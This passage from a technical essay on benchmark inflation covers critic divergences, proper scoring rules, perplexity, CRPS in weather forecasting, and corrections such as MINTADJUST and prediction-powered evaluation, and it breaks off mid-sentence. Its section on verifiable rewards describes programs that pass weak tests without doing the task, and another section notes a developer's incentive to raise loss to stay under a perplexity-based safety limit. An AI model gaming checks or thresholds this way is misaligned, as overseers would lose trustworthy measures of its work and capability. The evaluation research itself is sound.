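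Results can also vary with the critic's architecture, its training settings, the software framework and even the driver version. Gulrajani and colleagues therefore insist that every study using such a benchmark use the same implementation. A shared implementation makes scores comparable, but also gives developers a fixed architecture to imitate in their discriminators.

The method has also failed at its main purpose with diffusion models. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Generalization in Diffusion Distillation via Probability Flow Distance*, trained models on between 64 and 65,536 images generated by another diffusion model. The models went from memorising their training images to producing new ones as the number of images grew. The neural network divergence did not track this change. It got worse in the middle of the range, where image quality dropped, and gave identical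 values for 256 and 65,536 training images.

Zhang and colleagues used only 50,000 generated images, about one five-hundredth of the number used for the CNN divergence. But a model that had memorised 256 images would repeat each of them almost 200 times in a sample of that size, which should have been enough to detect. The critic may have failed to detect the repetition because it memorised both fixed sets and separated them equally well whichever model it was scoring. The experiment shows that a new critic does not guarantee a useful measure of memorisation, but it does not test the procedure that Gulrajani and colleagues recommended.

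*PolyGraph Discrepancy* (Krimmel, Hartout and colleagues, 2025) reduces computation by not training a deep critic. It evaluates models that generate graphs, which are networks of connected points such as molecules. It describes each graph by standard numerical features, then uses TabPFN, a pretrained classifier for tabular data, to separate real graphs from generated ones. TabPFN is fast and needs no tuning, which removes much of the variation between implementations. The classifier learns from half of the graphs and is scored on the other half, so memorising examples cannot raise the measured separation.

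In Krimmel and colleagues' main test, the score tracked quality well. They trained six versions of the diffusion model DiGress with between 15 and 90 generation steps, and compared each version's score with the share of its graphs that met the dataset's structural rules. The correlation was 0.99, against 0.71 to 0.83 for versions of MMD. They still suggest checking separately whether the graphs are new and different from each other.

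They also compared diffusion models with autoregressive ones, which build a graph piece by piece as a language model builds a text. None of these models was trained against a critic, so the comparison cannot reveal a bias towards GANs, but it shows that a trained classifier can rank models differently from a simpler measure of quality. On one dataset, the diffusion model ESGG produced the largest share of valid, unique and new graphs, at 93.9%, but its classifier score was 47.7, where lower is better. AutoGraph, an autoregressive model, had a share of 85.7% but a much better score of 34.1, probably because its graphs matched the real ones in properties that the validity rules do not cover.

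## When the training loss can serve as the benchmark

A resemblance between training and evaluation does not always mislead. Training on BLEU made language models better at following instructions, people preferred pictures from generators trained with FD-loss, and Im and colleagues found that critics did not strongly favour GANs trained on their own criteria. In those cases the researchers needed further evidence, such as human ratings, to rule out a false gain. For some tasks a developer can go further and use the training loss itself as the benchmark. This is sound if four conditions hold:

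- The measure is what the user wants, or very close to it.
- On average, nothing scores better than the true distribution.
- The evaluator computes the measure on held-out data.
- A model cannot improve its score by giving up something that matters to the user.

In practice, a measure only approximates what the user wants, so a developer also has to know what the measure leaves out and whether neglecting it could raise a model's score.

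### Scores that reward honest forecasts

A scoring rule grades a probabilistic forecast after the outcome is known. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best average score by reporting the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other forecast scores worse on average. The usual loss for language models, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome, is strictly proper.

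Suppose a bent coin lands heads 70% of the time, and a forecaster gives heads a probability of q. The loss is −ln q after heads and −ln(1 − q) after tails, so the average is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

The expected logarithmic loss is lowest where 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.7. The table compares this loss with a simpler score, the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

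| Forecast for heads | Average logarithmic loss (lower is better) | Average probability given to the outcome (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 70% (true) | 0.611 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.765 | 0.66 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.70 |

Using the simpler score as the loss would train a model to assign heads a probability of 1, and a benchmark using the same score would rank that model first. The logarithmic loss penalises this exaggeration. Forecasting 90% raises the expected loss by 0.154, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the forecast from the truth.

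Strictly proper scores all rate the true probability as the best forecast, but they can rank imperfect forecasts differently. Suppose an event has a 1% chance, and one forecaster says 0.01% while another says 3%. Under the logarithmic loss, the first forecaster does worse, with an expected loss 0.036 above that of a 1% forecast, compared with 0.009 for the second. The Brier score, which is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, is also strictly proper, but it favors the first forecaster, with excesses of 0.0001 and 0.0004. An insurer would probably prefer the 3% forecast, because the other is too low by a factor of 100. Every real model is imperfect, so a developer needs a proper score whose penalties suit the model's use.

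### Perplexity

Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that a language model's log-perplexity is its next-word loss averaged over every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Perplexity is the exponential of that average. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, reduces the same loss.

A model can lower its expected log-perplexity on held-out text only by predicting that text better. Log-perplexity measures how well the model predicts existing text, whereas BLEU and learned metrics score text that the model writes, which the model can fill with phrases that the metric overrates.

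In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers and informing safety standards. He bases his argument on compression, since a model that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits. He considers most other techniques in modern AI to be ways of using the intelligence that comes from training such a compressor.

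Pachocki also published results for OpenAI's base models, which have only been pretrained. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. A fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the geometric mean probability given to the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%. Equivalently, the storage needed per token fell from 1.43 bits to 1.10.

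The evaluation group METR analysed these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which describes the test data as a fixed held-out set from OpenAI's own codebase, on which OpenAI had scored 13 models. Two straight lines fitted to the results show log-perplexity falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

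### Held-out text can still favour one model

Keeping the test text out of training prevents memorisation, but a model still scores better if its training data resemble that text. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used ten question-answering benchmarks rather than loss on a fixed dataset to compare models trained on different collections of text, even though the benchmarks made their results noisier.

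The philosopher Toby Ord raised a similar objection to OpenAI's graph. Recent models train on more code, so a test made of code could exaggerate their general progress. The evidence on this is mildly reassuring. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured perplexity on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, using only text written after the models' training data ended. The three measurements correlated strongly across 19 models. But these were models with published weights, not OpenAI's, and their perplexities on smaller individual datasets did not always agree as well. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that the graph's shape is an artefact, but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out set is small.

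Log-perplexity is also hard to compare between model families, because it is an average per token and models divide text into tokens differently. If one model gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.25 as a single token, the loss is 1.39. If another model splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 0.5, the word's probability is still 0.25 but the average loss is 0.69. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters removes the difference. Ivanov's figures include a correction of this kind, but Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's figures may not fully account for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

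### What a lower loss says about usefulness

If two base models share a tokenizer and have similar training data, the one with the lower held-out loss is the better predictor of that kind of text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's.

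Most users, however, want a working program or an answer to a question, not a predictor of text, and developers now train for such tasks with reinforcement learning after pretraining. A base model's loss doesn't measure the effect of this later training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved greatly.

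Ivanov estimated how much progress is not reflected in the loss. The 19 models had all had reasoning training, and each had a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A linear formula using only the base model's log-perplexity and the release date explained 90% of the variation in that score. At a fixed perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best models with published weights improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of that improvement came without a better loss. The sample is small, with 19 models over 18 months, and Ivanov is unsure that the result applies to the leading companies' models.

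A fall in loss also need not produce an equal jump on benchmarks. According to Techkoll, METR found no sudden acceleration in two capability indexes to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use a long output. A model can write pages of reasoning before it answers a benchmark question, whereas perplexity scores one prediction at a time, so a model can get better at using those pages while its loss barely moves.

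Using perplexity as a safety limit would also reverse the incentive. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A developer near such a limit would want a higher loss. A proper score would not protect against this incentive, because a model can predict badly in many ways. Ivanov's example is a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to text containing Z, but the model could still be arbitrarily capable.

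### A good likelihood with 99% noise

*A note on the evaluation of generative models* gives a limit case for the gap between likelihood and the quality of a model's output. Let p be an excellent model of images and let q produce pure noise. Combine them into a model that uses p for 1% of its samples and q for the other 99%. For any image x,

log[0.01·p(x) + 0.99·q(x)] ≥ log[0.01·p(x)] = log p(x) − ln 100.

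The combined model's log-likelihood therefore drops by at most ln 100, about 4.61 nats, per image, although 99 of every 100 images it generates are worthless. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* adds that two models can differ by thousands of nats on CIFAR-10. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the drop per value is at most 0.0015 nats, or 0.002 bits. Real NVP, which was trained on likelihood and scored 3.54 bits per dimension, would score at most 3.542 if it were combined in the same way.

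The argument also applies to text. If a language model wrote gibberish for 99 documents in 100, its log-perplexity on documents of 1,000 tokens would rise by at most 0.0046, about a fifth of the yearly improvement in OpenAI's models before 2026.

The clean model still has the higher likelihood, so a perfect fit would contain no noise. But a model with limited capacity cannot fit everything, and training would leave the noise in if removing it meant losing more than 4.61 nats elsewhere. A model can therefore improve on a proper score while getting worse in a way that matters.

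Whether the noise matters depends on how people use the model. Suppose part of a photograph is missing and the combined model has to fill it in. Once the model has seen the rest of the photograph, the weight on its good component becomes

1 / (1 + 99·q(x)/p(x)),

where x is now the visible part. If p gives the visible part a million times the probability that q does, this weight is 99.99%, so the model fills the gap almost exactly as p would. A prompt of ordinary text would do the same for the language model, which would write gibberish only when starting from a blank page. Held-out likelihood is thus a reasonable benchmark for compression or for filling in missing data, but a poor one for generating pictures from nothing.

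Replacing the noise with stored training images makes the model's samples look real 99% of the time, and again lowers the log-likelihood by at most 4.61 nats. We therefore can't infer much about likelihood from sample quality either.

### Weather forecasts and the CRPS

Weather forecasting comes closer to meeting the conditions, because users really do want accurate probabilities. Forecasters produce an ensemble, a set of possible futures, and commonly score it with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If F(z) is the forecast probability that a quantity such as temperature will be at most z, and y is the value that occurs, then

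CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz,

where 1[z ≥ y] is 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. For an ensemble of N values x₁ to x_N, this equals

(1/N) Σ |xₙ − y| − (1/(2N²)) Σ Σ |xₙ − xₘ|.

The first term is the average error of the ensemble's members. The second rewards spread, so an ensemble does not score worse merely for representing uncertainty. *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026) notes that for a single forecast the score equals the absolute error.

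Suppose the temperature will be either 10 or 14 degrees, with equal probability. An ensemble with one member at each value has an average error of 2 and gets a credit of 1 for its spread, so its CRPS is 1 whichever happens. An ensemble with both members at 12 has the same average error but no spread, so its CRPS is 2. Lower is better, so CRPS favors the ensemble that matches the true distribution. CRPS is strictly proper for a single quantity like this one.

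In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) trained Google DeepMind's model FGN directly on this score. At each training step, the model generates two forecasts. The loss is their CRPS, corrected for the small ensemble and averaged over every location, altitude and weather variable. NeuralGCM, Graph-EFM, FuXi-ENS and AIFS-CRPS also use CRPS or a modified form of it in training.

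### Two stations that move together

CRPS is proper for each place separately, but averaging it over places ignores how outcomes at different places are related. Suppose two nearby stations each have an even chance of 0 or 20 millimetres of rain, and the same storm always hits both or misses both. A model that forecasts this correctly gets the same average CRPS as one that gets the chances right at each station but treats the stations as independent.

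| | Correct model | Independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Average CRPS at each station | 5 | 5 |
| Forecast chance of 40 mm in total | 50% | 25% |
| Average CRPS for the total | 10 | 12.5 |

Both models get the same place-by-place score, so neither training nor testing on that score would favour the correct one. Yet if a river flooded whenever the two stations together got 40 millimetres of rain, the independent model would estimate the flood risk at half its true value. Scoring the models on the total rainfall instead would reveal this error.

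Alet and colleagues acknowledged the problem and checked for it. They computed CRPS on averages and maxima over areas from 120 to 3,828 kilometres wide. They also scored quantities that depend on two forecast variables, such as wind speed, which combines east–west and north–south components. Because blurring can lower some error scores, they compared the amount of fine and coarse detail in the forecasts with that in real weather. Finally, they predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones and measured their distance from the real tracks.

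The FGN paper compares its model with GenCast, a diffusion model trained on the joint distribution of the weather across all locations. If training on CRPS computed separately at each location had improved that score without improving the forecasts, FGN's lead should have been smaller on the other measures.

| Measure | FGN's average improvement over GenCast |
|---|---|
| CRPS at each place | 6.5% |
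| CRPS of area averages | 8.7% |
| CRPS of area maxima | 7.5% |
| CRPS of wind speed | 4.8% |
| CRPS of a pressure-related difference between two altitudes | 7.8% |

FGN kept its lead over GenCast on cyclone tracks. For forecasts three to five and a half days ahead, its average tracks were about as accurate as GenCast's with one day less lead time. Part of that advantage may come from FGN's shorter time steps, which make cyclones easier to track, but a version of FGN with GenCast's 12-hour steps was still more accurate than GenCast beyond two days. FGN is also a larger model, but a smaller version without the extra training still beat GenCast on almost everything, so size is not the main reason for the lead.

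The loss did not require this success, which Alet and colleagues attribute to the architecture. All the randomness in a forecast step comes from just 32 numbers, which together influence about 87 million output values. The model therefore cannot vary each place independently, and they speculate that learning the real relationships between places is the easiest way to do well everywhere. The restriction may be slightly too tight, since some humidity forecasts contain a faint honeycomb pattern that matches the network's internal grid and could be a false correlation between neighbouring places.

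Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, show that a model can score well on CRPS and still produce a bad joint forecast. They trained a diffusion model to forecast weekly sea levels at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast and compared it with random draws from past years. The model beat those draws on CRPS at every station, two to twelve weeks ahead. But it did worse than the draws at every lead time on the variogram score, which compares the forecast differences between pairs of stations with the differences that occurred.

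They also ran a shuffle test, in which they randomly reordered the 500 values forecast for each station, separately for each station. Every station keeps the same set of values, so its CRPS cannot change, but the links between stations disappear. The same shuffle would turn the correct rain model above into the independent one. In the test, shuffling changed the variogram score considerably but barely changed the energy score, an extension of CRPS to many quantities at once. The energy score is strictly proper for joint forecasts, so in theory it should detect the lost links, but in practice errors at individual stations dominated the score. A developer who checks a CRPS-trained model only with the energy score could easily miss a serious failure.

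In a simplified model of the atmosphere, the gap between CRPS skill and variogram skill remained even with 170 years' worth of training data. The diffusion model's variogram skill was 75% of its CRPS skill, compared with 91% for forecasts of similar spread computed from the system's own equations. Howard and Barnes did not train their model on CRPS, so their results show that CRPS does not reveal the fault, but not that training on CRPS causes it.

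### Tasks with an exact checker

For some tasks, a program can check whether an output succeeds, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one, running code against tests, or verifying every step of a formal proof. Training on such a checker is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and Raschka writes that it has had most of the field's attention in recent years. If passing the check is exactly what the user wants, a developer can train and test on the same checker, provided the test problems are new.

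A model gets the best expected log-likelihood or CRPS, both proper scores, only by matching the whole distribution, including its rare cases. A checker tests only whether each output passes, so a model that always writes the same correct proof gets full marks. That is fine for a user who wants one proof but not for one who wants several approaches.

More often, the checker tests something slightly different from the task. If the tests for a sorting program check only that its output is in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. If they check only a few fixed inputs, a program can store the expected outputs. An answer checker accepts the right number even when the reasoning is wrong. A proof checker can guarantee that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. If the statement accidentally assumes that some number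 is both odd and even, anything follows from that assumption, and the checker will correctly accept a worthless proof.

Such gaps matter more on hard problems. Suppose 2% of a model's programs are wrong but pass the tests. If 60% are correct, only about one passing program in 30 is wrong. If the problems are so hard that only 1% are correct, two passing programs in three are wrong. All passing programs get the same reward, so on hard problems training will mostly reinforce wrong ones.

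New problems don't expose a loophole if their tests share it. If the tests for new sorting exercises check only that the output is in order, a program that returns an empty list will still pass. Running the program on hidden inputs catches stored answers, but someone has to notice that the tests don't require the output to contain the same items as the input before that requirement can be added.

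## Detecting and correcting the bias

Few benchmarks meet the conditions for scoring a model on its own training loss, so evaluators need ways to detect and correct inflated scores. The easiest methods use only automatic metrics. They can show that a score is inflated, but measuring by how much requires human ratings or another direct test of the final task.

### Training on each metric and scoring on all of them

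A crossed design compares several versions of one model, each optimised for a different metric:

1. Choose a starting model and several metrics.
2. For each metric, make a version of the model optimised for that metric alone, using the same data and the same amount of optimisation.
3. Score the starting model and every version on every metric.
4. Divide each version's gain on a metric by the gain of the version optimised for that metric.

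The last step is to measure how much of the achievable gain carries over from one metric to another. Yang and colleagues' comparison of encoders for FD-loss allows this measurement, as does the experiment in which Kovacs and colleagues chose among 128 translations with each metric in turn. Their average scores give the following percentages.

| Metric used to choose | Gain on MetricX | Gain on XCOMET-XXL | Gain on CometKiwi-XXL |
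|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX | 100% | 42% | 25% |
| XCOMET-XXL | 36% | 100% | 46% |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 16% | 57% | 100% |

The largest carry-over is between CometKiwi and XCOMET, which belong to the same family. Choosing with any of the three metrics lowered the overlap score chrF by 5.5 to 6.9 points, while choosing with chrF itself raised it by only 1.4.

These percentages do not separate better translations from shared errors. In the shared-error model, if the two metrics are equally accurate, the carry-over is

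(var(Q) + r·var(e)) / (var(Q) + var(e)).

A carry-over of 57% could mean that 57% of the gain is real quality and the errors are unrelated (r = 0), or that none of the gain is real and r = 0.57. As long as r is not negative, the carry-over is an upper limit on the real share, so at least 43% of the gain is error.

If r is negative, the held-out metric understates the improvement. Pombal and colleagues say this may happen with overlap scores, but they leave open how much of the disagreement between overlap scores and learned metrics is bias. The drop in chrF is therefore a reason to get human ratings.

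For methods that only select outputs, a crossed design requires little more than scoring them. For training methods, it requires a full run per metric, and more if the developer repeats runs to measure chance variation. The design can't reveal an error that all its metrics share, because optimising any one of them would raise the others too.

### Choosing a held-out metric

A good held-out metric differs from the metric used in development in its architecture, its training data and the people who supplied its ratings. A different architecture alone is weak protection, since Inception and ResNet-50 made some of the same errors.

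An evaluator who has human ratings for a set of outputs can estimate the overlap in errors directly. Let a be the correlation between the two metrics, and let b and c be their correlations with the human ratings. The correlation that remains after allowing for quality is

r = (a − bc) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²)).

For COMET and BLEURT, a is 0.75. If each had a correlation of 0.5 with quality, r would be (0.75 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.67. A third metric that was equally accurate but had a correlation of only 0.3 with COMET would give r = 0.07. It would be a much better check on a system optimised for COMET, even though it agrees less with COMET.

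Noise in the ratings makes this estimate of r too high, because the ratings miss some of the true quality that both metrics detect, and this gets counted as shared error. Two independent raters can solve this problem if their scores and the metrics are on the same scale. The evaluator subtracts the first rater's scores from one metric and the second rater's scores from the other. The covariance of the two differences is the covariance of the metrics' errors, since the raters' errors are unrelated.

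The rated outputs should include some from optimised systems, because two metrics may have unrelated errors on ordinary translations but both overrate the unusual ones that optimisation produces.

### Combining several metrics

If metrics have different errors, averaging them cancels part of the error. Kovacs and colleagues tested this for choosing among 128 candidate translations. Their most successful method ranked the candidates under each metric, averaged each candidate's ranks and kept the one with the best average. Using ranks avoids having to put the metrics on a common scale. The group combined learned metrics with overlap scores such as BLEU and chrF, and left out metrics whose licences forbid commercial use.

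Human raters gave this method the best overall score, significantly better than greedy decoding (p < 0.001). It came first in five of the six language pairs, all except English to Hindi. The table gives the average error scores for the two pairs with a breakdown by type of text. Lower scores are better.

| Text | Greedy | Chosen with MetricX | Chosen by average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, news | 1.95 | 3.47 | 2.16 |
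| English to German, user reviews | 3.66 | 3.30 | 2.81 |
| English to German, social media | 1.29 | 1.17 | 1.04 |
| English to German, speech | 3.59 | 3.37 | 2.88 |
| Chinese to English, news | 3.56 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| Chinese to English, user reviews | 2.28 | 2.93 | 2.06 |
| Chinese to English, manuals | 1.70 | 2.60 | 1.58 |

Average rank beat greedy decoding on five of the seven types of text, though none of these differences was significant by itself. In the earlier example of the customer's order, average rank avoided the mistake that MetricX and XCOMET shared.

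Combining closely related metrics worked less well. One method used the reference-free version of MetricX to pick the best 32 candidates, then used MetricX to choose among them. For Chinese to English, its translations had more errors than those from greedy decoding on all three types of text.

The shared-error model explains the difference. If k metrics have equally large errors and every pair has an error correlation of r, the error in their average has variance

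var(e)·(1 + (k − 1)r)/k.

If five metrics each have error variance var(e) = 1, the variance of their average error is 0.2 when the errors are uncorrelated (r = 0) but 0.6 when each pair has correlation r = 0.5. Adding more metrics cannot reduce this variance below r.

The same calculation shows why an average, such as WMT25's five-part ranking, still fails as a benchmark once developers optimise it. With all other values as in the earlier example of 100 candidates, choosing by the average of five metrics with r = 0.5 gives a true quality of 1.98, up from 1.77 with one metric. The average score is 3.17, which overstates quality by 1.19. Combining metrics improves the chosen output and reduces the inflation, but the remaining inflation is large enough to put the system ahead of better rivals.

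Using many metrics in development also leaves fewer for evaluation. Kovacs and colleagues found that combinations of metrics tended to score best on the metrics most strongly represented in them, but they also found gains on metrics outside the combination. One combination included no metrics from the XCOMET or CometKiwi families, yet it scored better on both than any single metric from outside those families.

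The main drawback is the amount of computation. Using a quality-estimation model to reduce 128 candidates to 32, then comparing those only with each other, cuts the scores needed per metric from about 16,000 to about 1,000.

### Predicting the score without interference

Pombal and colleagues devised a correction called MINTADJUST that needs no human ratings. The evaluator takes translations from systems that did not use the interfering metric and trains a regression model on them to predict that metric from other metrics. The model's prediction then replaces the inflated score of each translation under evaluation.

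Suppose ordinary translations with a chrF of 50 and a CometKiwi score of 80 usually have a COMET score of 85. If a system that uses COMET to choose its outputs produces a translation with the same chrF and CometKiwi scores but a COMET score of 89, MINTADJUST replaces the 89 with about 85.

One correction method trains a regression model to predict COMET scores from chrF, CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX, using Tower-v2's own greedy translations as training data. The method was tested on WMT24, where Tower-v2 had used COMET to choose its translations. Automatic metrics ranked Tower-v2 first in all 11 language pairs, but human raters did not.

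The researchers measured success by soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, it compares the statistical confidence that one is better based on metric scores with the same confidence based on human ratings. A perfect match scores 1. The table covers only pairs that include Tower-v2, and the last column covers only its comparisons with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Method | All pairs | Pairs with strong systems |
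|---|---|---|
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| XCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| AutoRank | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |

Across all pairs, the correction made almost no difference. It helped slightly against strong systems, but that result is based on at most 32 comparisons. Replacing COMET with MetricX or XCOMET alone gave lower accuracy than keeping the inflated COMET score.

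The results also depended on which metrics the regression model used. Accuracy over all pairs was 0.8512 with only reference-based metrics, 0.8199 with only quality-estimation models and 0.6074 with only overlap scores. Using only reference-based metrics and training on translations from other systems raised it to 0.8656. These higher figures are promising, but the researchers found them by comparing options on the test data, so they might not hold in a new competition.

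MINTADJUST takes little compute, but its inputs limit what it can correct. If selecting translations with COMET also inflates their XCOMET scores, the predicted score keeps part of the inflation. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on a varied set of metrics to dilute it. The evaluator must also know which metric interfered and have translations that metric did not influence. Such translations may not exist if, for example, a developer used the metric to filter a model's pretraining data.

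### Correcting a metric with human ratings

Prediction-powered evaluation uses a small number of human ratings to correct a metric computed on a much larger set of outputs. In its simplest form,

corrected score = average metric score + average of (human rating − metric score) on a rated sample.

Suppose the metric and human ratings both run from 0 to 1. A system's average metric score over all its outputs is 0.80, and people rate a random sample of those outputs 0.12 lower on average than the metric does. The corrected score is 0.80 − 0.12 = 0.68.

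The evaluator has to measure this gap separately for each system, because optimising a system for the metric changes the gap. If the first system was optimised for the metric and a rival was not, the gap measured for one may not apply to the other.

| | Optimised system | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Average metric score | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Human rating minus metric score | −0.12 | −0.02 |
| Corrected with its own gap | 0.68 | 0.73 |
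| Corrected with the average gap (−0.07) | 0.73 | 0.68 |

Subtracting each system's own gap from its metric score gives the right scores and puts the rival first, but subtracting a common gap from both leaves the metric's wrong order unchanged. Because the correction depends on each system's own gap, one measured on last year's systems, or on an earlier version of this one, is not a safe correction.

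*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies this method to comparisons between translation systems. It takes the difference between two systems' scores on the same sentence and multiplies the metric's difference by a factor λ. At λ = 1, the method corrects the full metric score, as in the example above. At λ = 0, it uses only the human ratings. The evaluator sets λ according to how well the metric's differences match the human ones, so an uninformative metric gets little weight. For any fixed λ, the result is correct on average, however biased the metric is.

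The metric's accuracy affects only how many ratings the evaluator needs. If there are many more unrated outputs than rated ones, the share of ratings saved is about the square of the correlation between the metric's differences and the human differences. With a correlation of 0.4, the evaluator therefore saves only about 16% of the ratings. The table gives this estimated saving, averaged over pairs of systems.

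| Test set | Best metric | Saving with best metric | Saving with BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2022 | MetricX | 15.5% | 1.3% |
| English to Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese to English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| English to Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 0.3% |
| Japanese to English, 2023 | CometKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | not listed |

An evaluation that would otherwise need 1,000 rated sentences would still need between 814 and 907 with the best metric. The method somewhat reduces the number of human ratings needed but cannot replace human evaluation. The reduction could be even smaller for systems optimised for the metric, because differences in its scores may then match differences in human ratings less closely.

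When Gao, Sicilia and Shi calculated 95% confidence intervals from an AI judge's scores alone, the intervals were narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Prediction-powered intervals using the same judge contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human ratings alone.

The standard significance test for this method can produce too many false positives when the rated sample is small. In simulations with 20 rated sentences and no real difference between the systems, its false positive rate was as high as 12.3% instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test, which repeatedly flips the signs of the differences at random to see what chance alone would produce, kept the rate close to 5%.

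It also matters that people rate both systems on the same sentences. Using different sentences for each system more than doubled the variance of the prediction-powered estimate on all three 2022 test sets, but increased it by only 11% to 12% on the two 2023 test sets.

### Training against a measure that adapts

A developer can also make the training objective harder to exploit. Kovacs and colleagues suggest training translation metrics adversarially, so that they learn to detect the faults that selection produces. Gao, Zhou and colleagues did something similar for images with AdvFD, which adds a learning encoder to FD-loss. The method alternates between two steps:

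- Update the generator to reduce the Fréchet distance on the three frozen encoders (SigLIP, Inception and MAE) and on the learning encoder.
- Freeze the generator and update the learning encoder to increase the distance between real and generated images.

The learning encoder starts as a copy of Inception and changes once for every two generator updates. If the generator adds a noise pattern that the frozen encoders cannot detect, the learning encoder can raise the distance by becoming sensitive to that pattern.

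The Fréchet distance can also rise while the images stay the same, because doubling every feature multiplies it by four. AdvFD prevents this by rescaling the features so that those of real images always have a mean of zero and an identity covariance matrix. The JiT-B generator's FID was 0.79 with this rescaling and 10.69 without it.

The table compares the two methods on FID and on FD-r3, the average over the three encoders that neither method used in training. Lower is better.

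| Generator | FID with FD-loss | FID with AdvFD | FD-r3 with FD-loss | FD-r3 with AdvFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B | 1.00 | 0.79 | 8.45 | 6.03 |
| JiT-L | 0.77 | 0.73 | 5.46 | 3.20 |
| JiT-H | 0.75 | 0.72 | 4.44 | 2.93 |
| pMF-L | 0.78 | 0.77 | 2.72 | 2.57 |
| pMF-H | 0.77 | 0.74 | 2.69 | 2.50 |

The JiT generators improved by 29% to 41% on the held-out encoders, and the two pMF generators by 6% to 7%. JiT-H, which had trailed REPA-E and RAE-XL on FD-r3 with FD-loss, now beat both.

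Two controls on JiT-B show that the improvement came from letting the encoder learn. With the extra encoder frozen, FD-r3 was 8.71, slightly worse than with FD-loss alone. Training with FD-loss for as long as AdvFD takes gave an FD-r3 of 8.63 and worsened FID from 1.00 to 1.71.

AdvFD does not make FID trustworthy. Every generator in the table still has a better FID than real photographs, even though its FD-r3 is at least 2.5 times as high. FD-r3 may also not be fully held out. Of four weights for the learning encoder in JiT-B, the one used gave the best FD-r3, and the researchers may have chosen it for that reason. They collected no human ratings and tested only ImageNet pictures at one resolution. AdvFD makes training slower but does not slow down image generation.

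Training a new critic for evaluation applies the same idea, but if the generator was trained with AdvFD, the critic should not resemble the learning encoder.

### Human ratings, early stopping and disclosure

When the metrics disagree, or when a developer has optimised a system for any metric related to them, human ratings should decide. Raters should judge the competing systems on the same inputs without knowing which system produced each output. Several people should rate each output if possible. Human rating is expensive even with one rater per translation, as in the evaluation by Kovacs and colleagues, which covered almost 30,000 translations.

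The number of ratings depends mostly on how small a difference matters. Suppose the difference between two systems' error scores on the same sentence has a standard deviation of 5 points, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.5 at the usual 5% significance level. The required number of sentences is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (5/0.5)² = 784.

Detecting a difference of 1 point would take a quarter as many. Prediction-powered evaluation with a metric that saves 15.5% would reduce 784 to about 660.

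Developers cannot collect this many ratings at every stage of training, but they can check a held-out metric regularly and stop training when it no longer improves. In the JiT-B run trained on Inception features, a developer watching the CLIP ratio would have kept the step-50,000 model, while one watching the Inception ratio would have continued training.

Early stopping fails if the held-out metric shares the errors that training exploits, because the held-out scores will then keep improving too. The metric used to decide when to stop also helps choose the model, so the developer needs a different metric, or human ratings, to evaluate the final result. A small set of human ratings at a few points in training would show whether the held-out metric is still reliable.

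All of these checks depend on knowing which metrics shaped a system. An evaluator cannot choose a held-out metric without this information, and MINTADJUST needs to know which score to correct. Developers should therefore publish:

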